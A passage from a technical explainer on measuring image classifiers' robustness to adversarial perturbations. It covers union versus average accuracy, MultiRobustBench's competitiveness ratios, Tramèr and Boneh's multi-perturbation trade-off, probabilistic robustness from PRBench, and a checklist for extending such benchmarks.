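The evaluator can draw the whole curve from one number per image, the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds, found by binary search if necessary. Accuracy at any budget is the share of images that the model classified correctly before the attack and whose smallest successful budget is larger than that. Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. If two models both end at 0% accuracy, one that gets there after 10 iterations is less resistant to the attack than one that gets there after 100.

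The range of attack strengths also matters. Kang and colleagues suggest starting at a strength where a network trained against the attack classifies attacked images about as accurately as an ordinary network classifies unaltered ones, and stopping where the attack greatly reduces the trained network's accuracy or the images confuse people. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges from their own results, the l-1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

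### Average, worst attack and union

There are several ways to combine a model's results under different attacks. Suppose a model keeps 70% accuracy under a patch attack, 80% under rotation and 75% under pixel noise. The average is 75%, the expected accuracy if each attack is equally common. The lowest is 70%, the relevant figure for an attacker who must use the same method on every picture.

If an attacker can pick the best method for each image, the model's accuracy falls to its union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under all three attacks. The attacks break 30, 20 and 25 out of 100 images, but union accuracy also depends on how much those groups overlap.

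| Overlap | Images broken by at least one attack | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 25% |
| As expected if failures are independent | 58 | 42% |
| Complete: the patch breaks every image that the others break | 30 | 70% |

In general, if the accuracies are a₁ to aₙ, union accuracy U satisfies

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − aᵢ)) ≤ U ≤ the smallest aᵢ.

The interval widens quickly as attacks are added. If ten attacks each leave 90% accuracy, the union accuracy can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. Finding the exact value requires results for each image, but most papers publish only the percentages.

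#### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* runs 180 attacks (nine types at 20 strengths) on each of 16 CIFAR-10 models. Like UAR, it divides a model's accuracy by that of a specialist, in this case a ResNet-18 trained against the attack in question. It calls the result the competitiveness ratio:

CR = 100 × (model's accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy).

One leaderboard ranks models by their average ratio over the 180 attacks and the other by their lowest. The best average is 67.76 and the best minimum is 3.30. A specialist can't exceed 100% accuracy, so a minimum of 3.30 means at least one attack reduces the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less, well below the 10% that guessing would give. The model's union accuracy over all the attacks can't be higher than that. The benchmark doesn't report union accuracy, and the minimum depends heavily on how strong the strongest attack settings are.

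The top three models on the minimum leaderboard rank only fourth, fifth and sixth on the average leaderboard, and they have the lowest accuracy on unaltered pictures. Longer training can also raise the average while lowering the minimum. This happened in one experiment with perceptual training, where elastic attacks caused the minimum to fall.

The benchmark also reports a stability constant, which is harder to interpret than the ratios. It is meant to show whether accuracy jumps between attacks of similar difficulty, and it is the largest value found by dividing the difference in accuracy between two attacks by their difference in difficulty. When two attacks are almost equally difficult, the divisor is close to zero, which probably explains values as high as 5,823.

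All nine types change the digital image without a visible patch, and most of the attacks are white-box. The leaderboards therefore cover only part of the range of attacks, and a different constraint or surrogate can reverse a ranking, as happened with the MixedNUTS ensemble.

### Trade-offs between types of change

A model may do badly against the union of several attacks because it was not trained on all of them, or because robustness to one conflicts with robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that such a conflict can occur, using a simple artificial task.

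Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with some fixed probability and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, their sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which makes them point to the wrong label, but can't flip the strong feature. An l-1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. After the l-infinity attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 as often as before and weak features that point to −1. An input with label −1 looks the same after the l-1 attack. No classifier can label both correctly, so every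 classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for l-infinity noise and rotations. Classifying photographs is far more complicated than this task, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable there. Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images do show a trade-off. In the table, the l-infinity budget is 4/255, and "second type" means l-1 noise in the first pair of columns and rotations with shifts in the second.

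| Training | Noise types: average | Noise types: union | Noise and rotation: average | Noise and rotation: union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity only | 44.9% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 8.7% |
| Second type only | 60.0% | 53.1% | 41.3% | 0.0% |
| Both, using every attacked copy | 62.5% | 59.4% | 73.0% | 65.2% |
| Both, using the worst copy | 64.1% | 61.1% | 72.4% | 65.7% |

Models trained against only one type of attack reached 71.0% accuracy against l-infinity noise and 66.2% against l-1 noise. Without any trade-off, a single model trained against both could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%, but the best one scored five points lower. Training time also grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

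With only two attacks, the share of images that survive exactly one is twice the difference between the average and the union. For the best model on the two noise types that share is 6%, so nearly every image survives both attacks or neither. For the network trained only on l-infinity noise it is 57%, so its average of 44.9% is a poor guide to how it performs against an attacker who can choose between the two attacks.

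Kang and colleagues found a similar drop in robustness on larger images. Networks trained on both l-infinity and elastic attacks reached an elastic UAR of at most 65, compared with 91 for networks trained on elastic attacks alone.

#### Union accuracy doesn't cover mixtures

An attacker may also apply two changes to the same picture. Tramèr and Boneh tested attackers who split one budget between the two changes, using, for example, 40% of the allowed rotation and 60% of the allowed noise. Mixing two kinds of noise lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing noise with rotation lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on MNIST from 83.8% to 62.6%.

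A linear model explains the small effect for noise. If one attack at full budget can lower the correct class's lead by a and the other by b, spending 40% on the first and 60% on the second lowers it by 0.4a + 0.6b, which can't exceed the larger of a and b. Rotation isn't an addition to the pixel values, so this argument doesn't apply to it. The chains in CARBEN give every change its full budget instead of splitting the budget between them.

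### Probability instead of the worst case

All these measures count an image as a failure if a single allowed change fools the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure how often random changes do. The probabilistic robustness of an image x with label y is

PR(x, γ) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y,

where δ is random noise of size γ. Their benchmark covers 229 models on seven datasets. These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise:

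| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

At a noise size of 0.03, which is close to 8/255, AutoAttack fools the ordinary model on every image, but random noise almost never does. Adversarial examples therefore exist around every image but make up only a tiny part of the allowed set.

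Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and they cautiously suggest that separate training methods for it may have limited practical use. Different denominators complicate this conclusion, because the noise columns count only images that the model classified correctly beforehand, while the AutoAttack column counts all images. Multiplying the noise results by the accuracy without an attack converts them to shares of all images. At the smaller noise size, this gives about 92.6% for the ordinary model and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, so someone who expects only faint random noise is better off with the ordinary model. At a noise size of 0.12, the adversarially trained model does better, with 79.5% compared with 44.6% for the ordinary model.

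The result also depends on the kind of noise. At a size of 0.1, the ordinary model scores 61.65% with uniform noise and 44.2% with Gaussian noise. An average of 99% could mean either that every image fails once in 100 tries or that one image in 100 always fails. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the share of images whose own probability of being classified correctly exceeds a threshold.

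Probabilistic robustness is a suitable measure for sensor noise and other accidental perturbations. Like accuracy under random rotations, it is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker, who can choose an atypical perturbation.

### Extending a benchmark

Someone who wants to add a patch or colour attack to a norm-bounded benchmark can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. **Fix the threat model.** Write down the attacker's goal, what they know, which changes they may make and whether they may mix them. Choose a range of budgets before looking at the results, using rules like those of Kang and colleagues.
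2. **Check the labels.** Show people a sample of the successful adversarial examples at the largest budget, without the original picture or the model's answer, and ask what each one shows. If they often disagree with the original label, lower the budget.
3. **Adapt the attack to the defence.** Tramèr and Boneh give a warning from MNIST. Networks trained against l-infinity noise learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which left l-1 and l-2 attacks with no gradient to follow. Gradient attacks suggested that a network trained on all three norms was robust, but attacks without gradients cut its accuracy to about half. Average the gradients of a randomised defence, add query and transfer attacks, and run each until its success stops rising. Test several defences too, because Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks have overfitted to the few public models on which everyone tries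 them.
4. **Record the cost.** Count queries to the target separately from calls to surrogates, note the running time and hardware, and include failed attempts. List the data and pretrained models that the attacker needed.
5. **Report results for each image.** Publish one row per picture, with the model's label before the attack, its label after each attack, the smallest successful budget and the number of queries. Anyone can then compute success rates with either denominator, draw the curves and find the union accuracy. When a new attack appears, its column can join the old ones without a rerun. The number of pictures still limits the precision: with 1,000 of them, a union accuracy of 61% has a margin of about three percentage points either way.
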